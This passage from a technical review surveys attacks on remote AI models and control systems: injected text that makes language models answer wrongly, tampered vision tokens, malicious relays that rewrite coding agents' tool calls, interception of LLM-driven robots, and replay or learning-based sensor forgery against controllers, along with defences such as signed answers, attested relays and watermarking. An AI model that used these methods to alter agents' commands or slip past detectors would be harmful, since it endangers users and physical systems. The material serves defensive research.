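Almost none of these attacks needed an adversarial perturbation, because an attacker who can write the commands does not need to fool a model. The same was true of the overwritten steering values in the small research cars. Authentication would have blocked the forged commands to the Raven II, the simulated factory and the drones, unless the attacker also controlled a trusted sender. Even the undetectable attacks on the TurtleBot and the paired arms required only multiplication and some knowledge of how the machines move.

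Shen and colleagues came closest to adversarial machine learning, since their false readings had to pass a learned detector and they used an image-generating model to fake the picture of the finished task. But they made the readings resemble those of a real arm in general and did not search for inputs that would exploit the detector's particular weaknesses, so the readings were closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples.

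Perturbations are more likely to be useful against robots that choose actions directly from images, or that send observations to a remote language model and act on its answer.

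## Remote AI models: altered queries and answers

Many programs and some robots send queries over the internet to a language model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, then act on the answers.

Besides the latest question, the query usually contains other material, such as the earlier conversation, standing instructions from the program's developer, pictures, or a list of tools the model may use. Some systems run the first part of the model on a device near the user and send only intermediate features, which are lists of numbers that represent a picture.

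The model's answer may be text for a person to read, but it may also contain a tool call, a structured command that names a function and its input values. An agent is a program that executes the model's tool calls, returns the results to the model and repeats. A reader may notice an odd change in text, but an agent may execute an altered tool call before anyone sees it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent receives file edits and commands as tool calls, so an alteration can change the software project.

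### Text added to a question

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied an attacker who can alter a question on its way to the model but never handles the answer. A malicious browser extension could do this. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and only adds text before or after the user's text.

In the notation used earlier, f is the model and g is whatever the attacker does to the data. For a question q, the attack succeeds if

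f(q) is correct and f(g(q)) is wrong.

This definition leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. It also doesn't require the altered question to stay close to the original. Fastowski and colleagues dropped that requirement because they wanted attacks that work on the first attempt, and because finding the smallest effective change would require access to the model's internals.

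The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three public collections of factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly. They added to the questions an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or a statement about something unrelated. For example, one question was who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. After a false statement that Marie Curie had won the prize, a model named her instead of Barbara McClintock.

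They asked each altered question ten times and scored the most common answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 30% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 50% | 22% |
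| LLaMA-2-13B | 76% | 65% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 55% | 43% | 26% |

The instruction to answer wrongly worked best on average, but it is a strange test of a model's factual knowledge, because a model that follows it has done what the query asked. The model also can't tell that the user didn't write the instruction. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly because its training rewarded following instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o presumably follows instructions at least as well and gave half as many wrong answers.

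The false statement is a better test of whether a model keeps to facts it has learned. GPT-4o resisted it well, doing no worse than with an unrelated statement, and LLaMA-3-8B made fewer mistakes after a false statement than after an unrelated one. Some of the errors may have had little to do with the attack, because the models had to answer in one to three words in these runs, and a correct answer was marked wrong if it didn't contain the reference answer's wording. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

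### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fastowski and colleagues tested whether these probabilities could reveal an altered question.

For an answer of T tokens, let pₜ be the probability of the token the model chose at step t, and pₜ,ᵢ the probability of the i-th most likely candidate at that step. They computed three measures:

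entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ,ᵢ log pₜ,ᵢ

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

average token probability = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The entropy covers only the ten most likely candidates, because OpenAI's service returns no more than ten. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Perplexity is 1 when the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

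On one collection of questions, the instruction to answer wrongly lowered GPT-4o-mini's average token probability from 95% to 75% and raised its perplexity from 1.07 to 1.48. A false statement left the perplexity almost unchanged, at 1.08, probably because it supplies a specific wrong answer, while the instruction leaves the model to pick one from many.

The researchers then trained random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, on the three measures. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained for one known type of added text averaged 95% for the instruction, 87% for the false statement and 89% for the unrelated one. A detector meant to catch all three averaged only 59%.

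A real user wouldn't know which attack to expect, so 59% is the more relevant figure. The higher figures may also be inflated, because the normal examples included only correct answers. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may partly have learned to recognise mistakes rather than attacks. The method also needs genuine token probabilities, and an attacker who intercepts the answer as well as the question could falsify them.

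### Altered image features

*Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that split a model between a device and the cloud. The device turns a picture into vision tokens, each a list of numbers, and the cloud combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. For one of the models tested, a picture took 1,225 tokens on average, or 4.8 megabytes.

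The attacker intercepts the tokens without access to either half of the model. Suppose the device sends L tokens, v₁ to v_L. The attacker must pass on the same number of tokens, each of the same length, because otherwise the cloud software would report an error. Only a share ρ of them may differ from the originals:

number of altered tokens ≤ ρL, with ρ = 0.1 in the main tests.

The researchers tried four simple changes on randomly chosen tokens: shuffling their positions, setting them to zero, adding noise, and reversing the sign of every number. They tested six models on four benchmarks. These are the accuracies on MMBench, a general test of questions about pictures:

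| Model | Unaltered | Shuffled | Set to zero | Noise | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.5% | 76.4% | 74.1% | 49.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 27.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 86.5% |

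Reversing the signs of a tenth of the tokens ruined the performance of all three Qwen models, regardless of size, but lowered the scores of the two larger InternVL models by less than four percentage points. An attack's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

The collapse would also be hard to miss. HallusionBench, another of the benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about half. The two smaller Qwen models scored zero on it, probably because they had stopped giving usable answers rather than because they gave convincing wrong ones. The attacker in this study aimed only to change the output, not to obtain a particular answer.

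Zhang and colleagues also tested a method of choosing which tokens to alter. It usually made only a modest difference compared with choosing at random, but on HallusionBench the largest InternVL model's accuracy was 52.3% with the method and 73.4% with random choice. Choosing the tokens took about 36 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 1.7 seconds to send them over a 5G connection. A small device on the link might be slower than the computing cluster used in the experiments, but it would still have plenty of time.

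The study tested no defence. The operator of such a system normally controls the software on both the device and the cloud server, so the two can share a key and attach a message authentication code to the tokens. The results apply to links without this protection, or to an attacker who has already bypassed it.

### Why a relay can change everything

Users often reach a provider through a relay, which many papers call a router. A relay offers many models through one address and one account. It may be cheaper than going to the provider directly, and some people use one to get around regional restrictions. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 25 popular agents and similar programs for which a custom address makes sense. Of these, 23 let users enter their own credentials or address. Those programs could work with a relay, but the count doesn't measure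 how many people use one.

Web encryption protects data between the two endpoints of a connection. With a relay there are two connections, one from the agent to the relay and one from the relay to the provider. The relay decrypts the query, reads which model the user wants, adds the credentials for that provider, then re-encrypts the query and sends it on. The answer returns the same way. Someone tapping either connection sees only encrypted data, but the relay can read and change everything that passes through it.

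An ordinary man-in-the-middle attacker has to break the encryption or pose as someone else. A relay between a user's agent and a remote model needs to do neither, because the user chose it as an endpoint. The agent can correctly verify that the relay sent the answer, but that check doesn't show whether the relay passed on what the model wrote. Users have agreed to let the relay read their traffic, but it can also rewrite it.

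Encrypting the entire message from the agent to the provider would remove that ability, but it would also hide the name of the requested model, which the relay needs to forward the query.

### What researchers found on real relays

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine (about 2%), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen (about 4%) used credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. These shares are best read as minimums, since a relay can forward traffic unchanged during a test and alter only selected traffic later.

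*Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes real thefts of both. It appears to refer to the same research, so it adds little independent evidence of how many ordinary users have lost money.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a study of four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, none of which checked whether an answer had changed on the way. The researchers also found no major provider that signed its tool calls. They tried three defences on the user's side: a filter that blocks any command its rules don't allow, a screen for unusual answers, and a permanent log of what the relay returned. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found attackers could evade all three.

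Luo and colleagues measured how altered answers could affect software by using their own relay to change the code that five recent models wrote to fix bugs in Django, a widely used web framework. They ran the public tests that a developer would see and a hidden security test. The changes raised the share of patches that failed the security test from 10.5% to 69.0%, but lowered the share that passed the public tests only from 58.1% to 51.7%.

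The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases where the public tests still passed. But the detailed results give the two percentages separately, so between 21% and 52% of patches must fall into both groups. That is still serious, because a developer would see passing tests and an agent reporting success. The evidence is clearer on APPS, a collection of programming problems, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests had the security weakness.

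In one case, the relay removed code that made untrusted text safe to display on a web page. Claude Code applied the change as if the model had written it, and all the usual tests passed. Defences that looked for suspicious content caught few of the altered answers on coding tasks. An altered command can be valid code, so checking where it came from is more useful.

### Signing what the agent will execute

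Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the part of each answer that the agent will execute. In their system, sign-c, a provider program in front of the model signs with a private key, and a program beside the agent, called a shim, checks the signature with the matching public key. The relay cannot forge a signature even if it knows the public key.

The provider's program signs a short record,

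b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.

Here, s identifies the session, t the turn in the conversation, q the query, and c the executable part of the answer. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The shim recomputes b from the query it sent and the answer it received, and lets the agent act only if the provider's signature is valid and the two records match exactly.

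The function κ puts the data into a standard form before hashing. Honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the raw answer. For an answer, κ drops the surrounding prose and keeps only the model's reason for stopping and the tool calls in their original order, each with its identifier, name and values. The fingerprint therefore stays the same when a relay reformats the answer and changes only if the command is altered.

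The other parts of the record prevent a relay from reusing genuine answers. If the relay resends an old answer, the session or turn number will be wrong, and if it attaches an answer to a different question, the query's fingerprint won't match. The shim also signs each outgoing query with its own key, so the provider can reject any query the relay has altered.

A relay might delete the signature so that the shim treats the provider as one that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a rule that an unsigned answer from this provider counts as a failure. It has to get both by a path the relay doesn't control, either directly from the provider's website or in the signed installation file. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the user will notice that.

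Signing and checking, with optional encryption of the message body, added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to calls that typically took 17.8 seconds. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of general agent tasks, sign-c reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero. Agents completed 80.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack. The shim rejected none of 694 genuine answers, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 0.4%. The tests also covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. Relays that reassemble a streamed answer or translate between providers' formats may cause more false rejections.

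A valid signature proves that the command came from the provider in response to that query, but not that the command is safe, since a model can make a mistake or follow a malicious instruction in a document it has read. The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, so a relay could still change a fact in a chatbot's answer. It also wouldn't help against a browser extension that alters the question before the shim signs it. The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves and suggest that providers could add a signature to each answer without changing its format.

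### Running the relay in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues secure the relay itself, without the provider's help. Their system, AEGIS, handles readable messages only inside an enclave, an area the processor isolates so that even the computer's owner can't look inside or change the running program. The rest of the relay, including accounts and billing, stays outside the enclave.

The user still needs to know which program the enclave is running. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the exact program it loaded. Before sending any part of the query, a small program on the user's computer makes four checks:

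1. The hardware maker's signature is valid, and the enclave is not in a debugging mode that would expose its contents.
2. The program's fingerprint matches a version that the user has already accepted.
3. The attestation contains a random number that the user's program has just generated, so it can't be an old one.
4. It also contains the fingerprint of the certificate used for the current encrypted connection. A relay therefore can't show an attestation from one machine and connect the user to another.

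If any check fails, nothing leaves the user's computer. If all succeed, the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which passes the query to the provider and returns the answer without changing a byte. The owner can choose among accounts and approved providers but can't redirect the query elsewhere, because the list of addresses is part of the attested program.

A fingerprint is useful only if someone has read the program it identifies. Xie and colleagues kept the message-handling part to 851 lines of code, and anyone can rebuild the program from its source and confirm that the fingerprint matches. The operator must also publish each version in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, which makes it hard to secretly give one user a different version. In a small test of how easy the code is to review, the researchers planted ten faults. Codex found eight and Claude Code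 found all ten.

All four kinds of attack tried on an ordinary relay succeeded: rewriting a command, swapping a software package for a malicious one, making changes only under chosen conditions, and stealing secrets. AEGIS blocked all four. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which the enclave accounted for 2.0. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

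Attestation proves which program is running, but users rely on the review to establish that the program is trustworthy. They also have to trust the hardware maker, and earlier researchers have broken into some types of enclave. The relay's owner can't read the messages but can still see their size and timing. Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces of a streamed answer, which a relay's owner could easily collect. They suggest padding the messages to hide their size but have not implemented this.

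Signatures need the provider's cooperation, and attestation needs the relay operator's. A dishonest operator is unlikely to cooperate, so users would have to refuse relays that can't produce an attestation. AEGIS protects all the text in both directions, and it protects a streamed answer piece by piece as it arrives. With signatures, the shim must hold back a tool call until it can check the whole command.

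### Robots that act on a remote model's answers

In *From Prompts to Motors* (2025), Shaikh, Varol and Virkki tested interception on a robot vacuum cleaner that consulted ChatGPT. They simulated the exchange between robot and model, then built a tabletop version, and finally modified a commercial vacuum cleaner. The modified cleaner recognised objects with YOLO, the detector that Wu and colleagues attacked through a USB camera.

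The attacker could read, insert and alter messages between the robot and the model. Shaikh and colleagues tested four scenarios with three versions of ChatGPT. The attacker added instructions to the query in two scenarios and changed the answer in the other two. The attacks bypassed safety rules, overrode motor commands and gave the user false reports. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, gives an example of a changed answer in which the model tells a robot to stop cleaning and the attacker replaces that command with one to continue.

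*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of a larger system, in which a wheeled robot sends its sensor data to a nearby server. The server adds the user's instructions, asks a remote language model for a plan and turns the plan into commands for the robot. The paper identifies six places where data cross into or out of a protected part of the system. The table compares this analysis with the experiments on the vacuum cleaner.

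| Link | What an attacker could change | Evidence in the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Instructions, status reports | Analysed only |
| Robot or server and remote model | Queries, plans, commands | Tested on a physical vacuum cleaner |
| Separate camera and server | Video | Analysed only |
| Outside services and the server or model | Maps, weather data, documents | Analysed only |
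| Server and robot | Movement commands, sensor data | Analysed only |
| Robot and its surroundings | What the sensors measure | Analysed only; physical spoofing, not interception |

Other researchers have tested some of these links on machines without a language model, such as the Raven II and the TurtleBot, but their results don't show how a language model would react to false sensor data. *RIPA* (2026) deals with a related danger, in which malicious instructions reach a language model through a ROS 2 robot's sensor data.

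Nagaraja and colleagues also traced three attacks from start to finish. Each begins with malicious content: a user's instruction, text placed in front of a camera, or a document that the model retrieves. The attacks build on published ones, but the analysis has not yet been tested on a physical robot. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across the field. Few of the 58 attacks and 61 defences it surveyed concerned the networks and message-passing software that connect a robot to its model. Liu, Guo and colleagues caution that this reflects how much researchers have studied the subject, not how dangerous it is.

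After an accident in the analysed system, an investigator couldn't tell whether the model gave a bad plan or someone altered a good one, because the provider doesn't sign its answers and the server keeps no tamper-proof log. Signed answers would show what the model had answered, if the server stored them.

The system also has no independent check between the plan and the motors. The server checks a plan's format but not whether its speeds and destinations are safe. Nagaraja and colleagues treat the model as untrustworthy even when nobody has interfered with it. A speed limit or forbidden zone enforced on the robot itself would stop some dangerous commands, whether they came from an attacker or the model.

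## Fake sensor readings in feedback control

A speed limit on a robot can stop a dangerous command, but not one that looks harmless and is wrong for the situation. A feedback controller repeatedly reads its sensors, compares the readings with a target and corrects its commands. If an attacker replaces the readings with ones that look normal, the controller makes no correction while the plant (the machine or process it controls) drifts towards damage. The students operating the Raven II could adjust to altered commands because they saw genuine video, but a controller fed false readings has no genuine feedback to adjust to.

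The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware from 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment facility. As Satchidanandan and Kumar describe in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the malware recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack. It then played the recording in a loop while it ran the centrifuges at abnormally high speeds, so that alarm software and control-room staff would receive normal values.

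### What the attacker knows

*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the plant. In each case the attacker sends harmful commands to the plant and false readings to the controller.

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Source of the false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | A recording of normal operation |
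| Statistical-duplicate | Complete | A simulation with the same statistics as the plant |
| Learning-based | The form of its equations, but not the numbers in them | A simulation using numbers the attacker estimated by watching |

Khojasteh and colleagues consider the learning-based attack more realistic than the statistical-duplicate one, since attackers rarely know a plant perfectly.

Most detectors calculate a residual, the difference between a reading and the value predicted by a model of the plant. This exposes crude forgeries, but a replayed recording fits the model. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate under certain stability conditions, so the alarm is no more likely to sound during an attack than at any other time.

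Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that an attacker who knows the plant and the controller's rule can create a statistical duplicate by simulating both, with random numbers in place of the plant's real disturbances. If these numbers have the same statistics as the real disturbances, the controller can't tell them apart.

### A secret signal in the commands

A watermark is a small, secret random signal added to the commands. Genuine readings must show its effect, while a recording shows the effect of an older watermark.

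Suppose x(k) is how far a tank's temperature is from its target at step k, and the controller receives the reading y(k). The tank and the controller follow

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

u(k) = −0.4y(k) + e(k),

where u is the command, w is a random disturbance with variance 1, and e is the watermark, with variance 0.25. Both average zero and take a new, independent value at each step. The controller knows its own command, so it can calculate the residual

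r(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k).

If the readings are honest, y equals x, and the residual is just w(k), with variance 1.

Now suppose an attacker replays a recording made under the same rule, with an older watermark e′ and older disturbances w′. The recorded readings satisfy

y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) − 0.4y(k) + e′(k) + w′(k),

but the controller's present command is −0.4y(k) + e(k). Subtracting gives

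r(k+1) = w′(k) + e′(k) − e(k).

The variances of independent signals add, so the residual now has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Without a watermark, the residual would be w′(k), with variance 1, the same as when there is no attack. The controller would respond to the recording with the same commands it gave while the attacker was recording, and nothing would look abnormal.

The replay also makes the residual correlate with the watermark. The average of r(k+1) × e(k) is zero for genuine readings and −0.25 during the replay. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) checks both the size of the residual and this correlation.

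The watermark disturbs the plant a little. With honest readings, the two equations combine into x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e(k) + w(k), so the variance of the temperature is

(1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.67.

Without the watermark, the variance would be 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33. The watermark therefore increases the variance by 25% and the typical deviation from the target by about 12%.

Detection also takes time, because a variance measured from a few readings is unreliable. Over 200 readings, the measured variance would typically be off by about 0.1 in normal operation and 0.15 during the replay, so an alarm set at 1.25 would be right most of the time. A watermark with variance 0.05 would increase the state variance by only 5%, but it would raise the residual's variance to just 1.1 during a replay, so the test would need about 18 times as many readings to be equally reliable.

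*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this as an optimisation problem in which the designer maximises the chance of detection within a limit on lost performance. Chen and colleagues solve a related problem for nonlinear plants, whose response isn't proportional to the command. They also show how to design the watermark and the controller together, though they tested this only in numerical simulations.

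Vehicles are harder still because a car's response to steering changes with its speed, so a residual that is normal at one moment may be suspicious at another. Porter and colleagues rescale each residual by the size expected at that moment, and their method detected replays in a simulated vehicle. They note that watermarking can't detect attacks whose effects never appear in the readings.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

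Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that an attacker who doesn't know the watermark can't keep distorting the readings without being detected. Their proof uses two tests. For the tank, test A averages the square of the residual, y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k), and the result should be 1. Test B averages the square of y(k+1) − 0.5y(k), which still contains the watermark, and the result should be 1.25. The table shows why the controller needs both tests.

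| Readings | Test A (should be 1) | Test B (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 | 1.25 |
| Replayed | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulated with noise of variance 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Simulated with noise of variance 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

To state the theorem, let v be the part of the residual that the real disturbance doesn't explain:

v(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k) − w(k).

An honest sensor gives v = 0. If the readings pass both tests as the number of steps T grows without limit, then

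(1/T) Σ v(k)² → 0.

A compromised sensor measures the true state, so it can compute the sum of the disturbance and the watermark, but it can't separate them. Falsifying the disturbance for a sustained period therefore also damages the watermark.

If the plant is stable without a controller, as the tank is, the average squared difference between the reported and true states also goes to zero. The true variance must then be the 1.67 calculated above, whatever readings the sensor reports.

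The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **A known model:** the controller knows the number 0.9, the effect of its commands and the variance of the disturbance.
- **A secret watermark:** the attacker may know its variance but not its values.
- **An honest actuator:** the device that acts on the plant applies the intended command, including the watermark.

The simplest version also requires a linear plant and normally distributed disturbances. For other disturbances, Satchidanandan and Kumar's method needs a watermark as strong as the disturbance, a much larger penalty than 25%.

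Satchidanandan and Kumar were mainly concerned with dishonest sensors and assumed that the network was already secure. Their mathematics also applies when an attacker alters readings on the sensor link, but an attacker on the command link can break its assumptions. As Khojasteh and colleagues point out, watermarking fails if the attacker can read the watermarked commands. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's design, the actuator adds the watermark itself, so the secret doesn't have to cross the command link.

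The theorem also concerns an average over unlimited time. A short burst of false readings doesn't affect that average, but it may be enough to wreck a machine. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore suggest repeating the tests over a limited number of recent readings. In their simulation of this method, the sensor began sending false readings at step 4,500, and the warning signal rose steadily from around that point. The watermark was as strong as the disturbance, so detection would have taken longer with a weaker one.

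### How much an attacker has to learn

In Khojasteh and colleagues' main example, the plant follows

x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The controller knows the system parameter a, but the attacker doesn't. The attacker watches the genuine readings and commands for L steps, estimates a, and then replaces the readings with ones simulated using the estimate â. Adding a watermark to the commands doesn't help, because the attacker can read every command.

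The controller checks whether the residual's variance is within a margin δ of its normal value σ². If P is the average square of the false readings, the variance over a long attack becomes

σ² + (â − a)²P.

The attack therefore stays hidden if |â − a| < √(δ/P). Using a standard estimation method, the attacker's long-run chance of success is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δ/P)^(L/2).

With δ/P = 0.1, this is 23% after watching for 20 steps, 82% after 50 and 98% after 100. A better estimation method could improve on these results.

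Khojasteh and colleagues also derived an upper limit that holds for any estimation method. If a is equally likely to be anywhere between −R and R, the chance of success is at most

(I + 1)/log₂(R/√(δ/P)),

where I is the number of bits of information about a that the attacker gained by watching. A controller that reveals less about the plant is thus harder to deceive. But the limit is loose. With the values in their numerical example it can't fall below 69%, even for an attacker who has learned nothing. By the same criterion, always guessing a = 0 would succeed only 37% of the time.

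In simulations, an attacker who had watched for eight steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of replay, because a short loop repeats the same 20 disturbances, and their variance is rarely close enough to normal to pass the test. A longer recording should be harder to detect.

The fixed margin δ also favours the learning attacker, because a controller with more readings could use a narrower margin without causing more false alarms. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked instead how long an attacker can hide from the best possible test. For a plant with a single state, the expected time is roughly

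2σ² log(1/η) / [(â − a)²P],

where a smaller η means that the controller demands more certainty. Suppose η = 0.01, which allows about a 5% chance of missing the attack, and the false readings vary as much as the tank's genuine ones. An attacker whose estimate is off by 0.1 could then hide for about 550 steps, and one whose estimate is off by 0.05 for about 2,200.

The error of a good estimate is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the learning time. An attacker who watches for twice as long can therefore stay hidden for about twice as long. The controller can speed up detection by using stronger commands, which make the false readings larger and any error in the attacker's model easier to detect. Rangi and colleagues proved that halving the detection time at least doubles the minimum energy the commands require.

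Khojasteh and colleagues tested a random signal meant to interfere with the attacker's learning. It reduced the attacker's success, but its variance was 9 or 16, compared with 1 for the disturbance. With their controller, this would raise the variance of the plant's state from 1 to 10 or 17. They also warn that strong noise can help some learning methods. Rangi and colleagues saw a similar benefit and attributed it to the larger false readings, which fits that warning better. They call the false-alarm rate in their simulations negligible, but their settings imply a rate of about 5%.

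A defender can also use adversarial machine learning to spoil the attacker's model. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on a simulated electric motor. They trained 30 neural networks to predict the motor's speed from its commands and earlier speeds. They calculated how changing each recorded speed would affect each network's prediction error, averaged the results across the networks, and changed the speeds in the direction that increased the error, up to a chosen limit. They altered only the speeds recorded just after the motor switched on or off, which reveal most about how it works.

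New networks trained on the altered data made larger errors than networks trained on data with equally strong random noise. The method also worked to some extent against an older estimation technique that doesn't use neural networks. But Fernandes and colleagues intend the method for decoys that attackers mistake for real plants, because false measurements could disturb a working plant.

### Controllers that learn without a model

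All these tests need a model of the plant to calculate the residual. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may not have one, because it may have learned only which actions have led to good results.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies when such a controller can still detect false readings. In the paper's setting, the plant has a limited number of states and the controller has a limited number of actions. After each action, the controller receives a reward and the plant moves to a new state, partly at random.

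The controller learns a number Q(i, j) for each state i and action j. This estimates the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Future rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. If V(i) is the highest Q available in state i, correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(i, j) = average of [reward + γV(next state)].

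The attacker watches the plant to estimate how often each action leads to each next state, and then feeds the controller false states that follow those estimates. If the estimates are wrong, the Bellman equation no longer balances. After each step, the detector therefore calculates

d = Q̂(i, j) − reward − γV̂(next state),

where the hats mark the controller's learned values. It averages d separately for each pair of state and action, leaving out pairs it has seen too rarely. It raises an alarm if any average is further from zero than (1 + γ)ε̄, where ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in Q̂. Without an attack, the average can be off by at most ε̄ because of the first term and γε̄ because of the last.

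Whether the detector works depends on how much the attacker's mistakes affect the expected reward. For one pair of state and action, let p be the true probability of each next state and p̂ the attacker's estimate. The effect is

Φ = |Σ (p − p̂)(reward + γV)|,

where the sum covers all possible next states and V is the true value. Let Φmin be the smallest Φ for any pair. The main theorem states that the detector is guaranteed to catch the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, if and only if

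Φmin > 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

The attacker's mistakes must therefore be large compared with the controller's. For example, if γ = 0.4 and ε̄ = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and Φmin must exceed 0.28.

The condition uses the smallest Φ because the controller might visit only the states that the attacker has modelled best. The alarm responds to the largest average, so it may still catch an attack when the condition fails. But if two next states are worth the same to the controller, an attacker can mistake one for the other without changing the expected reward, and the mistake leaves no trace.

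The defender needs the learned values, the rewards and a reliable limit on its own error, but doesn't need to know how the plant works. The rewards must also match the reported states. Even then, the defender can't calculate Φmin, which depends on what the attacker has learned, and so can't check whether the guarantee applies.

An attacker who is active only some of the time is harder to detect. If ν is the fraction of time under attack, the condition becomes νΦmin > 2(1 + γ)ε̄. At ν = 0.1, the attacker's mistakes must be ten times as large as under a constant attack for the guarantee to hold.

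The learning time the defender needs grows in proportion to the attacker's, because both sides' errors shrink with the square root of their learning time. Rani and Franceschetti tested this by simulating a walker that tries to stay near the middle of a line of 11 positions but often oversteps. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, and a straight line separated the combinations where the controller usually detected the attack from those where it usually didn't.

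Even with proportional growth, the defender's learning time can be long, because in the paper's formula it also grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. The simulation used γ = 0.4. Raising it to 0.9, for a controller that plans further ahead, would multiply the learning time by about 400. The paper presents proportional growth as a lower limit for any detector, but the proof relies on the condition derived for this detector, so another type might need less time.

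The result is difficult to apply to a learned controller in a robot or car. Such a controller often uses a neural network to process camera images, and there are far too many possible images to average each one separately. It is also hard to obtain a reliable bound on the network's error. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

### A watermark for a camera-guided robot arm

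A defender who lacks a model can learn one just for detection. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaces the live camera images with a recording.

A neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A second network predicts how these numbers should change over the next four frames, given the commands and their watermark. The detector compares the prediction with the images that arrive, adds up the evidence over time and calculates the probability of an attack. A learned policy adjusts the strength of the watermark and is penalized for disturbing the robot's movement or bringing the robot too close to the person.

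| Result | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Median time to detection | – | 1.23 seconds |

In the one remaining replay, the alarm sounded before the attack began. The false alarms are a serious limitation, because a robot that stopped in a fifth of its normal runs would be of little use in a factory.

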